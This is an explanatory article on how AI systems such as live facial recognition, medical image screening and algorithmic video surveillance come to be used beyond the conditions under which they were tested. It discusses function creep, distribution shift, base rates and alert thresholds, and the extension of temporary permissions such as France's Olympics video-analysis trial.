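# AI systems used beyond their evaluated scope after temporary deployment

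## What an evaluation covers and how a deployment can exceed it

London's Metropolitan Police ran fixed live facial recognition cameras in the borough of Croydon for six months. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in that time, and officers made 173 arrests. The force then planned to install the same kind of camera in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

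Live facial recognition software compares each passer-by's face with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for, and alerts staff to a likely match. The Croydon pilot was a temporary deployment, which is use that an authority permits for a limited time or occasion, such as an emergency, a pilot or a single event. Some AI systems deployed this way are used for longer than planned, in other places, or for tasks that nobody originally intended. Any testing took place under the original conditions and may be a poor guide to how the system will perform under the new ones.

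The Croydon figures show about one arrest for every 2,700 people. They do not include how many people the software wrongly flagged or how many wanted people it missed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a recurring fault of this kind in judgements about AI systems already in use. An organisation accurately collects figures for one purpose, and someone then reads them as evidence for a different claim.

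### What a test result covers

A test result applies to a system only within the scope of the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes that scope by five things: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome that testers record, and the period. In Reynolds's example, a developer scores a language model on legal questions that come with all the necessary materials. A law firm wants to connect the model to a database and have it draft research memos, with a lawyer checking each one. The developer and the firm would both call these "legal tasks", but the test and the planned use differ in all five respects.

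For a system at work among the public, a slightly longer list is handier. Its *evaluated scope* is the set of conditions under which testers obtained their results:

- the task, meaning what the software has to detect, predict or produce (finding a face on a watchlist is one task and spotting a fight is another, even on the same camera);
- the setting, which includes the place, the light and the crowding;
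- the population, meaning the people or cases that come before the system and how they get there;
- the operators, with their training, numbers and workload;
- the settings of the software itself, such as how close a match must be before it raises an alert;
- the software version;
- the period of the test;
- the consequence of an alert, which might be a second look at the screen or might be an arrest.

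Evaluators can easily overlook operators and consequences because neither is part of the software. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, imagine a railway company that wants software to rank job applicants. The ranking influences hiring staff partly by determining which applications they see first, and staff who are short of time may just take the top names. Testing the ranking model alone would not show how it affects the staff's decisions.

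An experiment supports the same point. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) cite a preregistered study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Participants who had help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources, although the models had done well when researchers tested them alone. Mukundan and colleagues also argue that if a trial finds that patients do better when doctors have an AI tool, the finding applies to the combination of model, doctors and workflow, and does not show that the model would do well without the doctors.

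The term "software version" also obscures many details of a system. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends that a test record should specify the model, its prompts, tools and permissions, the sources it retrieves from, its memory, the workflow and data, and how controls and monitoring are configured. All of these can change without a change in the product's name.

Adding a second test to the first may not fill the gaps, as a hypothetical case from Reynolds shows. Suppose a model answers 90% of benchmark questions in law correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research application. Suppose also that the application leaves out a controlling precedent on 20% of requests. Both test results would be accurate, but a fifth of the finished memos would still be seriously defective, because the benchmark did not test searching and the lawyers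 looked only for invented citations.

An evaluation result keeps some value just outside its scope. Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence from a narrower or broader range of cases should still count, but with less weight. They do not specify how much less, which is a matter of judgement.

### Five ways to go beyond it

A deployment can exceed its evaluated scope by running longer, moving to new places, serving new purposes, passing to new users or gaining new capabilities. These changes often happen together, but they call different parts of the evaluation into question.

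A successful trial does not show that a system will work reliably for years, although longer use looks like the most harmless way to exceed an evaluation because nothing else seems to change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, separates trials of a physical task from "sustained operation", which includes repeated execution, recovery and long-term support, and warns that success in a trial does not guarantee it. Something similar probably holds for cameras and clinical software. Staff in a pilot are often fresh and know that their superiors are watching the results. Three years later, staff on a night shift may be tired and under less scrutiny, and the software may have had several updates.

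The move from Croydon to Soho is a change of place, which alters the streets, the lighting and the mix of people who walk by, including the share who are on a watchlist. In August 2026, British Transport Police took live facial recognition to a different kind of place, London Underground stations, starting with Victoria (Liberty Investigates, *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, 2026).

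A deployment can exceed its evaluation when the system is used for a new purpose. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that its provider specifies and that assessors examine it for. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds. An employer may start using it to track attendance, or to check whether workers wear face masks and keep their distance during the Covid-19 pandemic. A test of how well the software recognises employees at the gate does not show how well it detects masks or judges whether people are two metres apart.

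New users can change what an alert means even when the software works as before. Liberty Investigates found two councils in the north of England, North Tyneside and Preston, running facial recognition on 193 and 130 cameras respectively. North Tyneside adds people to its watchlist at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston told the reporters that its only watchlist is on an indoor camera and lists people it has banned from the town hall. That camera is in a contact centre where residents get help with welfare and benefits. A match there leads to a quite different encounter from a match in a police operation, and different staff handle it.

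The same cameras are also an example of added capabilities. Sellers market them as able to detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and the buyer chooses which functions to switch on. Some councils have so far left facial recognition off. Police in Dallas are investing in cameras that come with facial recognition but say they do not plan to use it (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*). If they changed their minds, they would not need to buy or install anything, and a purchase or installation is when a council member or journalist would normally ask whether anybody had tested the new function. Neither North Tyneside nor Preston consulted the public before introducing the technology.

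The world can also change around a system that keeps doing the same job for the same users. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists shifting populations, adapting users, competitors' responses and changing economic conditions among the causes. The technical term is *distribution shift*, which means that the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was tested on. Any of the five expansions can also cause distribution shift, so the statistics don't distinguish an expansion from a change in the world. But an expansion is somebody's decision, and a rule can require a new test when that decision is made. When the world changes by itself, monitoring or a fixed expiry date is needed to prompt the question of retesting. Longer use falls somewhere between the two, because somebody decides to extend the permission but much of the risk comes from changes during the extra time.

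### Function creep and the dispute over it

Much of the literature on expanding systems uses the term *function creep*. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise new technology but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system (what it is supposed to do) that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change is transformative because the new use differs in kind from the old one, and imperceptible because it looks like more of the same. People who would have objected to the new use at the outset get no obvious moment to object.

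Koops also asked why authors call some expansions creep and others innovation. According to an earlier abstract of the article, reprinted in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, a change in kind is worrying partly for its own sake, and it becomes function creep when those involved do not sufficiently acknowledge that it is a change in kind and therefore needs discussion. On this account, the same new function could be innovation in one city and creep in another, depending on whether the authorities announced it and argued for it. The term is a reproach, with overtones of stealth and uncanniness. Koops thinks the reproach is useful because a critic who makes it is pointing out a break that others have presented as continuity, and is asking for the missing debate.

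Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI ethics in relation to humanitarian ethics, rejects this view. Kornweitz argues that face recognition and other algorithmic systems are "built to be repurposed" and normally change function, so treating each new function as an exception suggests that somebody had the system under control beforehand. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic had made a related argument earlier in the book *Infoglut*, quoted in the blog post *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015). He called the reuse of data "all but irresistible", since the tools that spot a customer about to change phone company can also be used to look for terrorists. Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, asked whether European Union policy on internet-connected devices amounted to planned function creep.

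Kornweitz's main case comes from the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence company, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. They were afraid even though the software's functions had not changed and, according to the agency, Palantir had no access to the database.

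The case shows that a merely possible use can put people at risk, but it is weaker as an objection to Koops. The agency had announced the partnership publicly, so no use expanded unnoticed, and it may be better to treat the episode as a separate problem. Kornweitz also says the standard definitions, including Koops's, rest on the technical properties of systems. That is only partly fair, because Koops relates function creep to policy spillovers, ratchet effects and slippery slopes, which are features of institutions and arguments.

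The sharper disagreement is over what to do. Koops recommends regularly assessing what a system is doing and explaining why any change fits its purpose. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou go further and propose building purpose limits into police software, so that it pauses when a new use may be incompatible and waits for a human to clear the case. Kornweitz replies that a pause can itself hurt people, such as those waiting for documents, and that the belief in control by design is what allows function creep. Kornweitz also argues that dominant interests decide what a system's proper purpose is. *function creep*, a course page on digital ethics that follows Koops's definition, raises the same question of who decides and proposes independent evaluation and democratic deliberation.

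If Kornweitz is right that repurposing is normal, the people who authorise a pilot should expect it and decide beforehand how to deal with it. That seems a reason to do more of the assessments Koops recommends.

Function creep and exceeding the evaluated scope overlap but differ. The cameras in Soho would do what the cameras in Croydon did, so the move is hardly function creep on Koops's definition, yet it takes them outside the conditions of the pilot. A police force could also test a new function very carefully and then introduce it without telling anyone. Critics would still have a case for calling that function creep, even though the evidence from the test was sound.

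### Why emergencies, pilots and events are different

Temporary deployments are prone to both problems. An epidemic or an opening ceremony leaves no time for a long validation study, so testers do what they can. Authorities may accept weaker evidence than they would for a permanent system, which is reasonable as long as the use will actually end.

The conditions of a temporary deployment are also unusual. The French trial of video-analysis software around the Paris 2024 Olympics took place in a city with exceptional crowds and policing. Pilots, by contrast, tend to run in conditions that are too favourable, with a site chosen by the organisers and the supplier's engineers close at hand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks, and study conditions far removed from real use, among the threats to generalising from a trial.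 It recommends that researchers specify the population, task, organisation and AI implementation to which they intend their findings to apply. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, also calls for a list of the uses, populations and settings that a test represents badly. With a pilot report in that form, the next town to consider the system could see which findings it cannot rely on.

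Consent can also be temporary, because people will accept things during an emergency that they would refuse as permanent arrangements, and legislators vote for things on the same basis. A *sunset clause* writes this limit into law by ending a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Without such a clause, or if lawmakers renew the permission out of habit, a system can become permanent although the public accepted it only as temporary.

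Expansion can still be the right decision. Pilots would have little point if nothing could ever follow from them, and Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, has argued that policing will fail unless it can "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). An expansion is legitimate when someone has tested the system under the new conditions and the responsible body has decided on it openly.

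Mukundan and colleagues use software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina as an example of how to approach testing. Good results on photographs justify relying on the software for that detection task. Using it to guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic requires further evidence from that clinic, and its permitted use can expand once that evidence is available. Open decision-making is a separate requirement. On those grounds, the campaign group Big Brother Watch has urged the Metropolitan Police to halt deployment of facial recognition until Parliament has legislated on it. A vote in Parliament would settle whether the police may use the cameras in Soho, but testing would still be needed to establish how accurately they work there.

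## Why test results do not carry over to new conditions

Software that raises alerts usually gives each case a score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Testers summarize its accuracy with two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of all other cases that do. Medical papers tend to report *specificity* instead of the false-positive rate. Specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

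Test results are not fixed properties of a product, because they depend on the threshold for raising an alert and on the images or data that reach the software. How useful the alerts are also depends on how rare real cases are, who responds and the consequences of a mistake. Most of the good evidence comes from medicine, where later tests usually reveal who was ill, whereas police forces seldom find out how many wanted people passed their cameras undetected.

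### Changed inputs

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial cancer-detection program on 22,673 breast X-rays from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged every score of 23 or more, the best single cut-off for all the machines together. With this cut-off, they flagged 23.5% of X-rays from Siemens machines and only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Sensitivity was 90.5% for Siemens and 65.7% for Philips.

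Differences between the women do not seem to explain the gap. After the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history, Philips scans still scored about ten points lower. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips scans, so the 65.7% sensitivity is a rough figure, but the difference in scores is based on thousands of images. A separate cut-off for the Philips machines raised sensitivity to 77.1%, but radiologists working without the program had reached 94.3% on the same scans. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may need their own cut-off and that others may be unsuitable for the program.

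The people who collect the images can change the inputs too. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease whose developers had used hospital photographs of dilated pupils. In India, field workers with little training took it from house to house and photographed undilated pupils with handheld cameras. The program caught 62.7% of the eyes that needed referral, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged for referral needed it.

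Regulatory approval does not guarantee that an AI system will perform well in new conditions. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, compared three eye-screening programs on patients in northern India and found specificities from 14% to 96%. One program reported disease in 89% of eyes, while the human grader found it in 27%. Another program, which had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, left the study after interim results showed low specificity.

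### Changed base rate

Even if the inputs look the same, alerts become less trustworthy when the thing to be detected becomes rarer. The *base rate* is how often that thing occurs among all the cases examined, and *precision* is the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real and trigger an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share that are false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that a face recognition system has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and that a million people walk past it.

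| Base rate | Wanted people | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | about 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. The number of false alerts barely changes, because the police are looking for almost none of the people who pass, but the number of correct alerts falls a hundredfold. To get back to 48% in the last row, the supplier would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

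In a real screening programme, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*) measured 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for Google's eye-screening tool in detecting severe disease. Only 3.7% of patients with usable photographs had severe disease, so just 50.7% of the tool's positive results were correct. That is respectable for screening, because a specialist examines the patient next.

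A pilot site can easily have an unusual base rate. Police may choose a street because wanted people often use it, then extend the cameras to places where wanted people are rarer. Precision will fall there even though the equipment is the same. Alert counts from a single event, such as the Paris Olympics, also depend on how many incidents there were to detect.

### Changed alert threshold

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of Google's mammography system at 12 London sites in two screening services. The researchers had set the system's threshold using data from 2016, and its results did not affect anyone's care during the test. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and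 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the system's recall rates over the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%.

The system distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had before. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. The earlier evaluation was therefore a good guide to how well the system would rank the new scans, but not to how many women it would recall.

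Work with text has had similarly mixed results. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) tested methods of scoring candidate biomedical terms for human curators to check. Thresholds meant to give 95% precision gave roughly 89% to 91% on data sets the developers had held back, but the paper's new scoring method still ranked the candidates better than a simple count of agreeing models.

Operators also change thresholds on purpose. During an emergency they may lower a threshold to miss fewer people, then raise it later because staff cannot keep up with the alerts. Each setting has its own sensitivity and false-positive rate, so combining the sensitivity from the low setting with the false-positive rate from the high one overstates how well the system performs at either.

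### When old test data can be corrected

Statisticians distinguish several kinds of distribution shift, and some allow a correction without a complete new test. Here *x* is the input, such as an image, and *y* is the truth about it, such as whether a person is ill. P denotes the probabilities in the test and Q those in use.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the meaning of each input does not:

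Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

An evaluator can reweight the old test cases by multiplying the contribution of each by Q(x) ÷ P(x), where Q(x) is how common that kind of input is in the new place and P(x) is how common it was in the test. For example, suppose software makes errors on 2% of daytime images and 12% of night images. If 80% of the test images are from daytime, the overall error rate is 4%. If only 30% of images at the new site are from daytime, the expected rate is 9%. The evaluator needs to know the new mix of day and night but doesn't need the right answers for any new image. The method fails if the test had no night images, because there is nothing to reweight, and it is unreliable if the test had only a handful.

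In *label shift*, the base rate changes but real cases and other cases each look as they did before:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y)

If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same at a fixed threshold, so the evaluator can calculate precision from the new base rate. This is equivalent to weighting each old case by Q(y) ÷ P(y), the new frequency of its class divided by the old frequency. Predicted probabilities also need adjusting. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may understate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. If the hospitals differ only in base rate, a predicted risk of 30% at the first should become about 49% at the second.

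Adjusting a model's predictions for the base rate at a new site can work well. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) trained models to predict antibiotic resistance at three sites and tested them at a fourth. Adjusting for the fourth site's resistance rate brought the predicted probabilities closer to the actual outcomes, with the largest gains where the rates differed most. But the adjustment used the site's actual rate, which was known only in retrospect. A hospital about to adopt the model would have to estimate it. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of software for detecting pneumonia in children, does not recommend its own base-rate correction as a general rule, because the correction requires a credible outside estimate of how common the disease is. Police planning cameras for a new street are unlikely to have an equally credible estimate of how common wanted people are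 there.

Moving an AI system to a new place often changes both its inputs and the base rate. In simulations where both shifted together, *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) found a range of conditions in which its base-rate correction failed.

Reweighting cannot help when Q(y | x) changes in an unknown way, so that the same input now has a different correct label. *CalibCause* (2026) reports an example with photographs of the retina. On one large collection of images, a model trained on that collection reached an agreement score of 0.746 with the human graders, where 1 would be perfect. A model trained without the collection reached 0.524. Part of the drop came from having much less training data and part from differences in the images, but the graders at the new site also drew the lines between stages of disease in different places. Resetting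 the second model's cut-offs using 200 local images with known grades raised its score only to 0.597.

Evaluators need new data when the software meets inputs that the old test lacked, when the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, or when the software is given a new task. Reweighting the old test results to match a new mix of inputs assumes that each input still has the same correct answer. Evaluators can use unlabelled images from the new site to detect a change in the mix, but they need at least some new cases with known answers to check that assumption.

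### Different operators

Reweighting cannot account for a change in who uses the software if the original test left people out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the 1,298-participant experiment that Mukundan and colleagues cite. Each participant received one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be relevant and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

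When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The group without a model chose the right course of action about as often as those using one, and had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition.

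The transcripts show why performance fell. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out information. The first message lacked necessary details in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. People then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct, and 39% of the conditions that people finally wrote down were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

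Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while real users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and how well they identified conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

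The participants were reading about invented patients, not describing their own symptoms. The models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher benchmark scores would help real users, and finding out requires testing with them again. Professional training does not remove the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

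### Different consequences of error

An error rate does not measure what happens to people after an error. In decision theory, if a false alert does harm F and a missed case does harm M, an alert is worthwhile when the probability that the case is real exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the software should raise an alert when that probability exceeds 1%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The 1% threshold can be reasonable when an alert only prompts someone to look at a screen again. If the same alert starts leading straight to a police stop, F rises and the old threshold is too low, even though the software makes the same errors.

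Google's experience in Thailand is an early and well-known example of problems that an accuracy test did not reveal. Before the tool was introduced, Thai nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who took up to ten weeks to reply. Google's tool could in principle deliver a result in ten minutes. One test of such software, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

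Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The tool rejected poor photographs to protect its accuracy, and clinics with bad lighting and long queues produced many of them. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which might mean losing a day's work. Some nurses believed these patients had no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours while people who had arrived at six in the morning waited.

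When the system rejected an image as ungradable in the clinics, the patient was automatically referred and had to travel. Rejections had no such consequence in tests on gradable images. The research team changed the procedure as well as the software. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, which replaced automatic referral.

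The benefit of a correct alert can also shrink in a new setting. Duggal and colleagues followed up 64 people whom a rural Indian screening service had referred to an eye doctor. They reached 28 by phone and could confirm that only nine had gone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

### Results that do transfer

A test result can still hold when conditions change. No two clinics or streets are identical, so if every difference voided a test, nobody could use any system. Some results transfer very well, including those for the Thai tool. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and measured 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease. Specialists who reviewed the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8%. The problems Beede and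 colleagues found were mainly in the photographs and the workflow, so the tool could still be accurate on usable images.

Brant and colleagues found comparable accuracy across 45 sites in India, after the tool had screened about 600,000 people there. This contrasts sharply with the results from handheld cameras in the house-to-house study. A likely reason is that conditions had changed less at the 45 sites. The tool's developers had used images from three Indian data sets, and staff dilated patients' pupils when the first photographs failed.

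A system's ability to rank cases often carries over to new conditions, as it did in London, while thresholds, predicted probabilities and precision need local adjustment. Ranking can also fail to carry over, as the Philips scans suggest. A good record elsewhere is a reason to expect a system to work and may justify a smaller local test. It cannot replace local testing where a failure would be serious, because even the successful transfers were confirmed only by checking.

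### Specifying the context and using operational data

A local test is useful only if it examines the right conditions. Holmes and colleagues propose that an organisation describe the context before it chooses any measurements. Managers, staff and people whom the system will affect help produce a "Context Brief", which records who makes which decisions, the pressures they work under, how the software might influence them and what remains unknown. The brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that need observation on site. In the example of an imagined railway company, the open questions include how often hiring staff override the software's ranking and whether anyone records these overrides.

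The brief should cover the planned use and likely variations on it, which makes it attractive for a pilot that may grow. Holmes and colleagues have not yet shown that the process works in a real deployment, and they acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills and up-to-date records it requires. An authority might manage only a page during an emergency, but that would still record which conditions the first decision assumed.

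*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* explains why months of logs from a running system may not replace the missing test. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, as when arrests are used to measure accuracy. The logs may not show how many opportunities there were for the event to occur. US crash reports for automated vehicles have this weakness, since a company that drives more miles will tend to have more crashes. The logs may also come from different conditions, or staff at two sites may record different things.

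The paper's remedy is an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first states the claim and then specifies the evidence that would support it, including who controls the data. Control matters because the operator usually holds the best records and also has an interest in the result. The contract is still only a concept, but its advice on timing is practical. An organisation should decide before deployment what to record, because it may not be able to reconstruct missing information later.

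Brant and colleagues show how routine use can yield proper evidence. About once a quarter, researchers drew a random sample of roughly 400 images from all those the tool had processed, regardless of its results. Three eye doctors graded each image, so the study could count missed disease as well as false alarms. The study kept only images on which all three reached agreement, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Its accuracy figures also exclude ungradable photographs, and the tool classed 20.9% of the sample as ungradable. Brant and colleagues describe the process as costly. Operators of video-analysis cameras could similarly have people review random stretches of footage, including hours in which the software raised no alert.

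## How temporary permissions are extended

A French law allowed police to try out video-analysis software around the Paris 2024 Olympics until 31 March 2025. Parliament has since extended the trial twice, and it is now due to end on 31 December 2030, more than six years after the Games. The software, a form of *algorithmic video surveillance*, analyses camera images and alerts staff to predefined events, such as a fire or an abandoned bag, without necessarily identifying anyone. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association that opposes the technology, reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the results were mixed and that the official evaluation committee criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness. Parliament has not made the software permanent, and has called its use "experimental" in each extension.

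### Pressure to continue

Ending a trial means switching off a system that is already running. The French trial used cameras that were already in place, so most of the cost of continuing it is software and staff time. A low future cost is a reason to continue a trial, but it is easy to confuse with money already spent, which is not.

The people who know a system best usually want to keep it. In September 2024 Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told members of parliament that the trial had gone well and that he favoured continuing it. He later became interior minister, and his 2026 law extended the trial to 2030. Suppliers such as Wintics and Videtics, which won contracts for the trial, also have an interest in continuing it, because a public trial is a good reference when selling to other cities. Passers-by whom the software wrongly flags seldom find out, so they do not organise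 against it.

Officials also risk more blame for switching software off than for keeping it. Suppose an official switches off the software at a station and someone leaves a bomb there a month later. Journalists will ask whether the software would have spotted the bag, and the official cannot prove that it wouldn't have. Keeping useless software running wastes some money and staff time, but hardly anyone will ask about that. An official who privately thinks the software does very little may therefore still prefer to keep it.

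People also get used to temporary measures. LDH (2025), the French human rights league, quoted a warning from France's national human rights commission that gradually extending private guards' power over public space makes their presence seem ordinary. The commission was discussing guards who control access to events, but the worry applies equally to cameras. La Quadrature du Net calls the French approach to video analysis a "strategy of small steps", in which no single step is large enough to provoke a full public debate. However, habituation is hard to distinguish from informed approval, because some people may accept the cameras after seeing them in use and finding them harmless.

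These pressures matter most when an evaluation is too weak to support a conclusion. When the National Assembly's law committee discussed the 2030 Winter Olympics, one deputy said that the trial's conditions had not allowed definitive conclusions. According to the minutes, the deputy blamed a shortage of time, which had affected both the choice of products and how technicians configured them. The law dates from May 2023, 14 months before the 2024 Paris Games.

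### Ratchets and sunset clauses

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a broader pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. The government takes on new powers in a war or a depression and afterwards gives up only some of them, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs called this a ratchet. Officials and businesses come to benefit from the new arrangements, courts set precedents, and the public's sense of what is normal shifts. The government may also use a leftover power for a new purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the country's banks.

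Higgs wrote mainly about economic controls, and his theory describes a tendency that need not hold in every case. An Olympic Games is also an unusual crisis because the host usually knows the date seven years ahead, so the French legislators who ran short of time could have started earlier.

Sunset clauses are the usual remedy. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes them from experimental laws. A sunset clause only sets an end date, whereas an experimental law applies a rule for a limited time, often only to one area or group, so that legislators can evaluate it before deciding whether to adopt it generally. An experimental law can therefore expire on time and still fail, if nobody has learned much from it. The French trial is both, and the French constitution has expressly allowed experimental provisions "for a limited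 purpose and duration" since 2003.

In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), Antonios Kouroutakis treats sunset clauses as a way for parliaments to keep control of governments. Ministers who want to keep a power must win another vote. How well this works depends on whether legislators ever vote against renewal.

The best-known sunset clauses in security law have mostly led to renewal. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, then repeatedly renewed and re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it more than 25 years later. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, which lapsed in 2020. A single renewal rate for all sunset clauses would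 mean little, because they cover everything from tax breaks to licensing boards.

The closest French precedent also involves software. In 2015 France let its intelligence services run algorithms on communications data to look for signs of terrorism, as an experiment until the end of 2018. Parliament extended the experiment to 2020 and then to 2021, and in July 2021 made it permanent. These cases are famous, and clauses that lapse attract less attention, so renewal is probably less common than the list suggests.

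### What happens after an inconclusive review

A simple model shows how much can depend on the rule for inconclusive reviews. Suppose each review of a temporary system has a 20% chance of finding that it works well, a 20% chance of finding that it works badly and a 60% chance of being inconclusive. Each system faces three independent reviews, and a bad result always ends its use.

If an inconclusive result leads to an extension, a system has an 80% chance of keeping its permission at each review, and the chance of keeping it through all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If an inconclusive result means that the permission lapses, the same system facing the same reviews needs a good result every time, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

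The table also includes a compromise that allows a system at most one inconclusive result. The last column shows what happens if better-designed trials cut the share of inconclusive results to 20%, with the rest split evenly between good and bad.

| Rule for an inconclusive result | Survive three reviews, 60% inconclusive | Survive three reviews, 20% inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Extend every time | 51.2% | 21.6% |
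| Extend once, then lapse | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Lapse every time | 0.8% | 6.4% |

When trials are weak, a system is 64 times as likely to survive under the most generous rule as under the strictest. Better trials reduce that ratio to about three. A legislature that cannot agree on a default could therefore make the choice matter less by funding a better trial.

Extending permission every time also leaves many surviving systems with no evidence in their favour. In the first column, 21.6% of all systems go through three inconclusive reviews, and these systems make up 42% of the survivors. By then they have been in use for a long time, which someone could easily mistake for success.

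Real reviews are not independent. If a trial is inconclusive because nobody recorded the events that the software missed, a second trial of the same design will be inconclusive for the same reason. In the extreme case, where every review of a system gives the same result as its first, 80% of systems survive under the generous rule and 20% under the strict one. A strict rule also discards useful systems that happened to get a poor trial. Its outcome may not be final, because legislators can restore a lapsed permission, as they did in France.

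### From March 2025 to December 2030

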